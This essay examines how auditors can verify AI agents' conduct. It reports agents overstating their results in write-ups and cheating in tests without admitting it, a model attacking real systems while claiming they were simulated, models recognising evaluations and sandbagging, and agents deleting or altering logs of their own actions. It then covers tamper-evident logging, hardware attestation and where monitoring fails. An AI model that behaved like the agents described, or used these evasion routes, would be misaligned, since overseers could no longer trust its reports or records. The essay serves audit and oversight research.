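An auditor who receives every file a developer holds still has to rely partly on text that the AI system wrote. The system writes its visible reasoning and the summaries of its work, and sometimes it can edit the files that record what it did. If the auditor runs new tests instead, the system may recognize them as tests and behave differently.

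### Write-ups that overstate the work

In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI compared agents' reports of their work with what the agents had done. The group asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop a new method of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5's method produced no gain.

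Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 runs will average about 1.5 points above the true score, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Readers can allow for this if they know how many runs there were, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some measures, while Sol's left them out.

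The problem was visible in the transcripts. In one, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. If a human researcher wrote that in a notebook and left it out of the paper, most people would call it fraud. Owen and Bye think it's unclear how far the models' behavior reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Without settling that question, an auditor can still tell that the summary is unreliable and that someone should count the runs in the log.

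Asking the model directly doesn't work reliably either. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models didn't consistently admit it and called their behavior wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. A model may have interpreted the rules differently from the institute, so the figure doesn't measure how often models lied.

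The auditor investigating the deleted database would do better to ask the agent "which commands did you send?" than "did you exceed your permissions?", because the auditor can check the first answer against the host's list of commands.

### Visible reasoning as evidence

In Epoch's experiment, the models' reasoning was more candid than their reports. Developers rely on candid reasoning when they use one AI system to monitor another. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system by reading its actions, its reasoning or both.

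Models often can't solve hard problems without writing out the steps, which is one reason to expect their written reasoning to be informative. This reason is getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report of 2 December, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

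Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. This is evidence that models can omit content, but the institute has no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting a similar decline, "a substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra compared with the company's earlier models.

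*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which visible reasoning can fail as evidence. In the database case, the agent might never mention that it had seen the label "production". It might mention the label in a shorthand that nobody else understands. Or it might mention it plainly, and the monitor might still draw the wrong conclusion. The first failure is the most serious because even a better monitor can't find information that the reasoning leaves out.

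A model may also need to write out its reasoning to complete a task, yet leave out its reasons for what it does, much as someone can add up a bill on paper without writing down why they want the total. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so an auditor can't assume that written reasoning is a full account just because the model needed it.

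Developers can help keep models' reasoning monitorable. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on its models' reasoning, a problem METR raised with Anthropic in 2025. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, researchers improved monitoring by asking models follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes experiments that trained models to write more informative reasoning. This worked even on models whose monitorability had already declined, but nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring.

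### Did the stated belief cause the action?

The most detailed test of a model's stated reasons comes from Anthropic's September 2026 investigation of the break-ins. While attacking real systems, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was inside a simulation. Anthropic tested whether that belief explained the attacks.

When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real for only 1% of its actions. It could recognize the evidence, but in the middle of its task it explained the evidence away or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

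Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the transcript and changed what it saw. At one of these points, the model was about to commit to publishing a harmful software package. When it saw stronger signs that the system was real, it said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. If the model had found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, casting doubt on that belief should have prevented many of the attacks.

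The belief did make some difference. When Anthropic added a line saying unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Other results bear on whether the model was sincere. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, and in 13% otherwise. When it conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time. In those cases its two answers contradict each other, so at least one can't have been an honest report of what it believed.

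But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and some of the behavior looks more like continuing a course of action already begun than like deceit. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A model with a settled plan to deceive would presumably have been harder to stop. The experiments are good evidence that the stated belief explains the attacks poorly, but much weaker evidence of any intention behind them.

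UK AISI had its own incident with the same model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

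### The defeat device

Car regulators have dealt with machines that detected when they were being tested. The United States approved new cars partly by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen sold almost 500,000 diesel cars there with what regulators call a defeat device, software that detected this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their emission controls fully during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

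Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that met the limit in the laboratory exceeded it by 5 to 35 times on the road. The researchers didn't need to read the software or even suspect that it existed.

However, the comparison couldn't prove intent. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted using the device only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The European Union, which had also relied on laboratory tests, began requiring road tests as well in 2017.

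Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch, so investigators could look for it in the code and ask who had ordered it. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone writing or wanting such a switch.

### What a passed test is worth

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) formalises the problem for audits of online platforms. An auditor sends queries through an interface that the platform provides for audits. The platform knows which queries are the auditor's, so it can answer them with a compliant model and give its customers a different one. If the answers meet the standard, they look exactly like those of an honest platform that meets it, so the auditor can't detect the substitution by sending more queries.

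Other work changes what the auditor can assume. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that the platform must stay consistent with the answers it gave the auditor, which rules out a system that treats tests differently from ordinary use. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) lets the platform detect every query but gives the auditor some idea of how an honest model would answer, so suspiciously good answers stand out. That helps with a familiar task such as approving loans, but few auditors could say in advance how often a new coding agent ought to fail.

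A system that recognizes only some tests is an intermediate case. Let *q* be its failure rate in ordinary use and *r* the share of tests it recognizes, and suppose it never fails a test it recognizes. Its failure rate under test is then

(1 − *r*)*q*.

As in the earlier example, 300 clean tests put a limit of about 1% on the failure rate under test. The limit for ordinary use is 1% ÷ (1 − *r*):

| Share of tests the system recognizes | Upper bound on failures in ordinary use |
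|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the 300 clean tests give no upper limit on failures in ordinary use. This is the worst case, because a system that recognizes a test may not behave any better as a result. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the system recognizes tests and how much that changes its behavior.

### Awareness and its effects

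There is much more evidence about the first of these than the second. UK AISI found that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Using 96% as *r* in the formula would be a mistake, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is. A model that also considers this in ordinary sessions hasn't learned to tell them apart from tests, and the figure for how often this happens in real use is missing.

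Anthropic has tried to measure awareness of being tested from its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's had a score indicating that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The model might have held back from something harmful, or it might have skipped a step that seemed pointless in a simulation. Only the first would make the model look safer in the test than it is.

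A model can also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming in a test, which Apollo Research (2026), an AI evaluation organization, calls "sandbagging". *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo received recognized tests so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo's response resembles the disclaimer a financial auditor issues when there isn't enough evidence to form an opinion.

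OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching. The finding concerns what the agents wrote, and they may have acted as before.

### Making tests harder to recognize

More realistic tests could help, but models may still recognise them. Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Their lower rate may be due to better training or to noticing the test more quickly. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on this.

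Misbehavior in a test is more informative than good behavior. A car that fails an emissions test on rollers is unlikely to be cleaner on the road, but one that passes may still be dirty. In Järviniemi and colleagues' results, models attacked targets they considered simulated, but they also attacked when they said real people would be harmed. This is a good reply to the objection that attacking a target the model considers simulated is no worse than shooting someone in a video game. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

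The closest equivalent of a road test is a sample of real use. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes how researchers audit social media either with automated accounts that imitate users or with volunteers. Volunteers could also let an auditor read their ordinary sessions with a coding agent. The agent would have no test to recognize, but the auditor would see private material, and most sessions would not include the conditions that lead the agent to do something dangerous. If an agent deletes live databases only when it finds a stray access token, an auditor could read thousands of sessions without one and learn nothing about the problem.

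### Comparing tests with ordinary use

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose checking the audit interface against a source that the platform doesn't control. The two sources needn't match perfectly. In one experiment, their method caught manipulation 70% of the time with 127 such checks out of 750 queries, although it relied on inferring people's gender from their names.

Suppose an auditor compares 200 of an AI system's decisions under test with its decisions on the same requests from ordinary accounts. Some will differ by chance or through errors in matching. Let *p* be the share that would match if the developer were honest, and γ the share of test decisions that someone or something has altered. The expected share of mismatches is

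γ*p* + (1 − γ)(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 95%, an honest system produces about 10 mismatches in 200 decisions, and it produces 16 or more less than one time in 20. If 10% of the test decisions are altered, the auditor should expect 28 mismatches and will almost certainly notice. If only 2% are altered, the expected number is about 14, and an auditor using a threshold of 16 will miss the problem about seven times in ten.

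The auditor must estimate *p* independently. A developer that persuaded the auditor to accept a 14% mismatch rate as normal could alter every tenth decision undetected. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare this requirement to the independence of financial auditors.

Rare failures are much harder to compare between tests and ordinary use. To detect reliably that an agent fails in 2% of ordinary sessions but 1% of tests, an auditor needs about 2,300 of each. If the rates are two in 10,000 and one in 10,000, the auditor needs about 235,000 of each. The tasks must also be similar, because a higher failure rate in ordinary use may only mean that customers set harder tasks.

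Records made outside the system help protect against tampering. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that agents running GPT-6 Astra had tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. If an agent can't write to a second copy of the log, altering the first does little damage and leaves a discrepancy for the auditor to find. Cryptographic methods can provide further protection.

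But an outside record of commands doesn't show why the system ran them. UK AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at evading a monitor that read only their actions. It still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to conceal or that takes long reasoning to carry out.

### Whose intent counts when an agent deletes a log?

Suppose the customer's lawyer has written to the developer about the deleted database. A week later the coding agent, while freeing disk space, erases the only detailed log of the session. Under Rule 37(e), the court can impose its most severe sanctions only if a party to the lawsuit, which here includes the developer but not the agent, intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

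The customer could argue that a company normally answers for what its employees do in the course of their work, and that the agent was doing the company's work. But the customer would need an intention to attribute to the company, and nobody has a reliable way to establish one in an AI model. Anthropic had the full transcript, replays and readings of the model's internal activity, and still couldn't say whether Mythos 5 was sincere. A court would usually have less evidence than that. If the agent had written "delete this before the lawyers see it", that would be strong evidence of a purpose, but the absence of such a sentence would prove little. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems which people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that greater capability doesn't justify that loss.

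A court can more easily examine what people did. It can ask whether the developer's staff knew that agents sometimes delete or alter records, and why they didn't remove the agent's access to the log when the lawyer's letter came. After OpenAI's disclosure, a developer would struggle to call such a deletion unforeseeable. Leaving the only copy of the log where the agent could delete it would probably count as a failure to take reasonable steps, which allows the judge to repair the harm to the customer's case.

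In many cases, courts still couldn't impose the severe sanctions. An executive might suspect that the agent tends to delete the records of bad runs but leave its permissions unchanged. The company would benefit even though no one ordered the deletion. Since *Hoffer*, even knowingly losing evidence isn't enough for these sanctions in the Second Circuit, so the customer would have to prove that the executive left the permissions unchanged *in order to* keep the log out of the case.

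An auditor can apply Bayes' rule to the missing log without settling any of this. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of its sessions, and deletes the log in 8% of the failed sessions and 1% of the others. The chance that a session with a missing log was a failure is then

(0.05 × 0.08) ÷ (0.05 × 0.08 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 30%,

six times the ordinary rate. This would be true whether the agent was hiding its failures or just produced more clutter when things went wrong. The deletion rates should come from ordinary use if possible, since the agent might recognize a test designed to measure them.

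Deterrence also has to influence how people at the developer set up its systems. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to keep a copy of the logs where the agent can't reach it, and there is a 2% chance each year that an agent will destroy a log needed in a lawsuit. A developer that considers only the money will pay for the copy if losing the log would cost it more than $10 million. If courts treat such deletions as accidents, losing the log will usually cost far less than that.

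Courts or legislators could make the developer pay for any log its agent destroys, regardless of intent. That would also penalize developers that had taken every reasonable precaution, so it would be fairer to apply the rule only when the agent could write to the only copy. Courts or legislators would still have to decide whether the developer or the customer was responsible, because customers often run coding agents on their own machines and set the permissions. If the customer had given the agent access to the log, fining the developer would do little to make the next customer more careful.

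## Records that cannot be altered unnoticed

To check whether someone edited a log, an auditor needs an earlier record of its contents that the editor couldn't alter. A full second copy would work, but it is bulky and exposes customers' data to whoever keeps it. One short cryptographic code can replace the copy and let an auditor detect a later change to any of millions of records. The code can't reveal actions that nobody recorded, so auditors also need other ways to find those.

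### From one hash to a million records

A digest, or hash, is a short code that reveals a change to a record. SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

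A hash is useless if the person who edits the record can also replace the hash. Someone else has to hold it, and a hash chain reduces how much they have to hold. Each hash in the chain covers one log entry together with the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2), h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3), and so on.

The last hash therefore depends on every entry. Suppose the log of the deleted database has five entries, and the third records that the volume was labelled "production". If someone changes "production" to "test" in that entry, h₃, h₄ and h₅ all change. An auditor who received h₅ on the day of the deletion can recompute the chain and see that the last hash no longer matches. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for AI agents, traces the method to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

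To check one old entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, the auditor has to process every later entry, and those may belong to other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. To check record 3 of eight against the root, the auditor needs three other hashes: that of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. Each doubling of the number of records adds only one hash, so checking one record in a million takes 20.

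Say the developer has a million session logs from one day. At midnight it builds a tree and sends the 32-byte root to an outside witness, such as a time-stamping service. Three months later it gives the insurer's auditor the log of the session in which the agent deleted the database, along with 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor then

1. hashes the log,
2. joins the result with the first of the 20 hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the other 19, and
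3. compares the final value with the root that the witness received.

Changing "production" to "test" after midnight on the day of the deletion would change the auditor's first hash and every value after it, including the last. The developer could build a new tree around the edited log, but the new root wouldn't match the one the witness holds. To pass the check, the developer would need 20 other hashes that lead from the edited log to the old root, and finding them is as hard as finding two files with the same hash.

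The method scales well. *Right to History* (2026) cites a finding by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees for billions of certificates. Its logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. Such proofs would make it hard for an AI developer to keep one version of the log for the auditor and another for a court.

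Merkle trees also ease the conflict between evidence and privacy. The auditor in the example learns nothing readable about the other 999,999 sessions. The developer can even delete a conversation at the user's request and keep only its hash, so that an auditor can still count how many conversations there were. (If records are short enough to guess, the developer should add a random value to each before hashing it, or someone could test guesses against the hash.)

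The witness has to be independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log in the operator's own trust domain still leaves the auditor trusting the operator. The developer also has to send roots to the witness often. If it sends one only at midnight and the agent deletes the database at three in the afternoon, someone has nine hours to rewrite the log before the witness receives a root that covers the deletion.

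### Valid chains of false records

These techniques protect a record from the moment its hash reaches the witness. They can't detect an event that nobody recorded, or a record that was already false. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a log of this kind for AI agents, lists completeness as a "non-goal".

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on Aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the log written by its harness, the software that runs the model, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. It worked correctly, since nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

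Records can also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the harness had rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with one model. They also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

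Deliberate omissions are also a realistic concern. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites experiments in which agents deleted entries about their own actions when asked to, and did so unprompted when deletion raised their reward. If an agent can delete an entry before the hash leaves the machine, the remaining entries will still form a valid chain.

### Hardware that vouches for a program

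Attested execution can stop a developer from inventing records before it sends the root. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that encrypts the program's memory and keeps even the computer's operator from reading or changing it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider checks what is running there. The processor hashes the code and configuration as they load, puts the hash in a report called an attestation, and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The report also contains a fresh number that the outsider chose, so the operator can't reuse an old report.

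In the database case, the developer could publish the code of its logging program and run it this way. An attestation would then show that the published program wrote the log, so the developer couldn't have written a more flattering one by hand. But the program would record whatever the model wrote, including a false explanation of why the model deleted the volume.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety tests. The developer sends its encrypted model to the protected environment, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code, the questions and the result. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same hash. This addresses the problem studied by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, in which a platform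 could answer auditors with one model and customers with another. It does not detect a single model that recognizes tests and behaves differently during them, because the model's hash stays the same.

The overhead of protected hardware has fallen quickly. Schnabl and colleagues paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) to run a small model on protected processors without graphics chips (GPUs), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. They expected suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured far less. Protection reduced throughput by about 1–3% with well-configured software, 30–40% with poorly configured software, and 10–13% in training. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, but a survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), also gives low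 figures of under 7% for one small model and almost nothing for a larger one. Overhead is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse protection, at least for running a model. However, Asad and Grunseid measured only performance and assumed the hardware was secure.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's system, users who rely on that security have to trust AMD not to have built in a back door, to keep its root keys safe and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. They also have to trust whoever physically houses the machine not to attack it.

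In 2025 researchers showed that physical attacks are practical. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a computer's memory and its slot. The processors encrypt identical data at the same address the same way each time, and the attackers exploited this to extract secrets. SC Media reported that TEE.fail used cheap, off-the-shelf electronics and could extract the keys that sign attestations, and that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran. A later attack, described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software.

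*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centers are harder to attack physically. This reassures a customer who worries about intruders, but it is much less reassuring to an auditor if the developer runs its own data center, because the guards then work for the examined party. An attestation is better evidence when a separate company houses the machines, or when an inspector can check them for added devices. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to break every system the auditor relies on. However, a single broken system could leak the model or the test questions.

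### Proof without trusting the chip

With verifiable inference, the auditor can rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip maker, as attestation requires. The developer attaches a zero-knowledge proof to the model's answer, showing that a stated computation produced it without revealing anything about the model's weights (the numbers set by training). In *NanoZK* (2026), the developer publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one set of weights. The auditor then supplies an input and receives an answer with a proof for each layer of the model. The auditor accepts the answer if every proof matches the commitment and the proofs link each layer to the next. The chance of accepting a false proof is about 3 in 10³⁷.

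Producing a proof is very slow, although checking one takes little computation. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. At that speed, proving a 100-word answer would take about four days. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a design for a model almost 100 times as large. The size of the proof and the time to check it stay constant in this design, but that doesn't make the proof quick to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still found that generating proofs used the most resources, and memory capacity limited what could be proved at all.

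If the developer had committed to its weights and sent the root hash of its logs to a witness, an auditor could ask for proofs of a few disputed replies instead of every answer. That might be practical for short replies, but a coding agent often reads tens of thousands of words before it issues a command, so proving that command could take much more computation.

The proof also has to cover the right claim. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that some systems prove only that there are private weights with which the publicly declared design would produce the answer. A dishonest provider can satisfy this with trivial weights and do far less computation than the declared model would require. Auditors therefore need the provider to commit to specific weights, and they have to run their safety tests on a model with the same commitment. Even then, the proof shows only that the model produced the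 command to delete the database, not that the command was justified.

### Grading an audit by its weakest part

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a framework that grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor, which technical components an AI auditor shares with the examined system, and who could have falsified the evidence.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
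|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model and version, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organization that the examined party pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed logs whose roots an outside witness holds |
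| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested execution or verifiable inference |

The evidence grades depend on which kinds of tampering an auditor could detect, whereas financial auditors rank evidence mainly by its source. At grade 0 the agent can change the evidence unnoticed, and at grade 1 the provider or host still can. At grade 2 an auditor can detect such rewriting once the witness has the root, and at grade 3 an auditor can also detect records that the provider invented beforehand. No grade protects against someone who has broken the hardware's signing keys. The evidence as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record that the conclusion depends on.

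The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If the insurer appoints and pays the auditor of the deleted database, and its policy guarantees access to the records, the audit gets a 3 for control of the auditor. But if the auditor uses another version of the agent's own model and reads ordinary provider logs, the other two grades are 1, and so is the overall grade. The second grade can't be higher than 1 if the developer won't say which components its system uses.

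The argument for this weakest-link rule is that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. A developer that controls the auditor can get a false report signed, and even a fully independent auditor can't reach a sound conclusion from a forged log. Averaging the scores would hide such a weakness. But the rule treats a 2 on one axis as equal to a 2 on another, and nobody has shown that they are.

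### Nine reviewers, two opinions

A developer might try to make up for shared components by using more AI reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey statistics to show how little this helps. If *n* reviewers each have the same chance of missing a fault, and ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' misses, they are worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. The formula comes from comparing averages. The average of *n* independent judgments has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one judgment. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, so the group's average is only as steady as that of a smaller independent group.

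*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges, which made the panel worth about two independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The judges came from seven model families, so using different vendors helps less than one might expect. They were evaluating text, and the correlation may differ for AI systems that audit agents.

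### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled a conventional internal audit. An agent checks invoices, and an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family to repeat the checks on the provider's logs. The model considers only faults that the first agent missed, and it involves four assumptions:

- Each agent misses 10% of faults.
- 90% of those misses have a common cause that defeats both agents.
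- The internal team reports 60% of the faults that its agent finds.
- Some faults are undetectable without tamper-evident records.

The second agent therefore has no chance with 90% of the faults that reach it, and it catches nearly all of the rest, or 9.9% of the total. The team reports 60% of those:

0.6 × 9.9% ≈ 5.9%.

This figure applies to two of the four kinds of fault in the model: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that suppresses a warning, and a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The audit finds no cases of the other two kinds, which are an operator's later changes to the log and secret coordination between the agents. Averaged over all four kinds, the audit finds 3.0% of faults.

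Nobody measured the 90% or the 60%. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the first from 80% to 95% and the second from 40% to 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out any faults the human team finds by itself. For both reasons, the 5.9% is not an estimate of the share of faults that real internal audits find. The zero for altered logs is more robust because it doesn't depend on either percentage. Even a better reviewer can't find a fault that the operator has removed from the only record without a trace.

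In the model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family on tamper-evident logs finds 8.9% of the kinds of fault it handles worst. An internal team with attested records and no shared AI components finds 51.6% of its worst kinds. On these assumptions, changing the reviewer's technology helps far more than hiring an outsider. But the internal team's audit has an overall grade of 1, even though it finds more of its worst kinds than an audit graded 2 on every axis, which finds 45.8%. Readers should therefore look at all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

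### The right length and the wrong content

None of the evidence grades measures completeness. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification company, made the web measurements that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, and 82 of the readings may have been partial. A witness or attested hardware would have certified those readings as readily as the complete ones.

Hillier found 298 pages whose digest changed between two readings, and 294 of them had the same length as before. Comparing only lengths would therefore have missed nearly 99% of the changes. An auditor needs both a hash to detect changed content and a separate count to detect missing content.

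Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to fill this gap by attaching a declared-scope statement to each record. In the database case, it might be "one session of six; tool replies saved only up to 4,000 characters". They keep this statement separate from their four evidence grades because completeness is independent of protection against tampering. Each higher grade rules out another kind of tampering, but even an attested log can be partial. An audit report should state what share of the important records have a declared scope.

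A log can also cover every action but record too little about each one to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records each database call without the query or the data that came back. The auditor can count the calls but can't tell which ones deleted anything.

### Numbering every action

The simplest way to check a log for missing entries is to give each action a sequence number. If a log contains requests 1, 2, 3 and 5, request 4 is missing. This works only if something outside the agent's control assigns the number when the action happens. If the logging software numbers entries as it writes them, an action it never records leaves no gap.

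An auditor also can't tell from the log alone whether requests are missing from the end. A log that stops at request 6 looks the same whether or not requests 7 and 8 existed. To check, the auditor needs the latest request number from someone other than the log's keeper, such as the hosting company.

Theodoro simulated how well gaps in sequence numbers can be used to estimate the true number of actions when the last numbers may be lost too. When records vanished one at a time, the 95% range calculated from the gaps included the true number in about 94% of trials. The range included it in no trials when records vanished in blocks of 12 actions, and in only 0.2% of trials when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers.

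A stricter approach, called fail-closed, stops the agent from acting until a record is safely in storage. The drawback is that the agent also stops working when the storage fails. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a draft standard that requires a record before any high-risk action and adds signed statements of completeness. According to another draft, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record. A fail-closed gateway can't record an action that bypasses it.

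### Comparing the log with someone else's record

An auditor needs a second record, from a different source, to test for actions that bypassed the log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example. A company claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent to outsiders in March. The agent's signed log passes verification and contains three such emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor needs further evidence to find out which happened.

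Zhao notes that such claims are harder to support than to disprove. A single email that the agent demonstrably sent without approval disproves the company's claim, provided the list of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the auditor needs an independent record that would have captured every such email. Valid signatures on the agent's own log cannot replace that record, however many there are, because an agent that left an unapproved email out of its log would produce the same log as one that never sent it.

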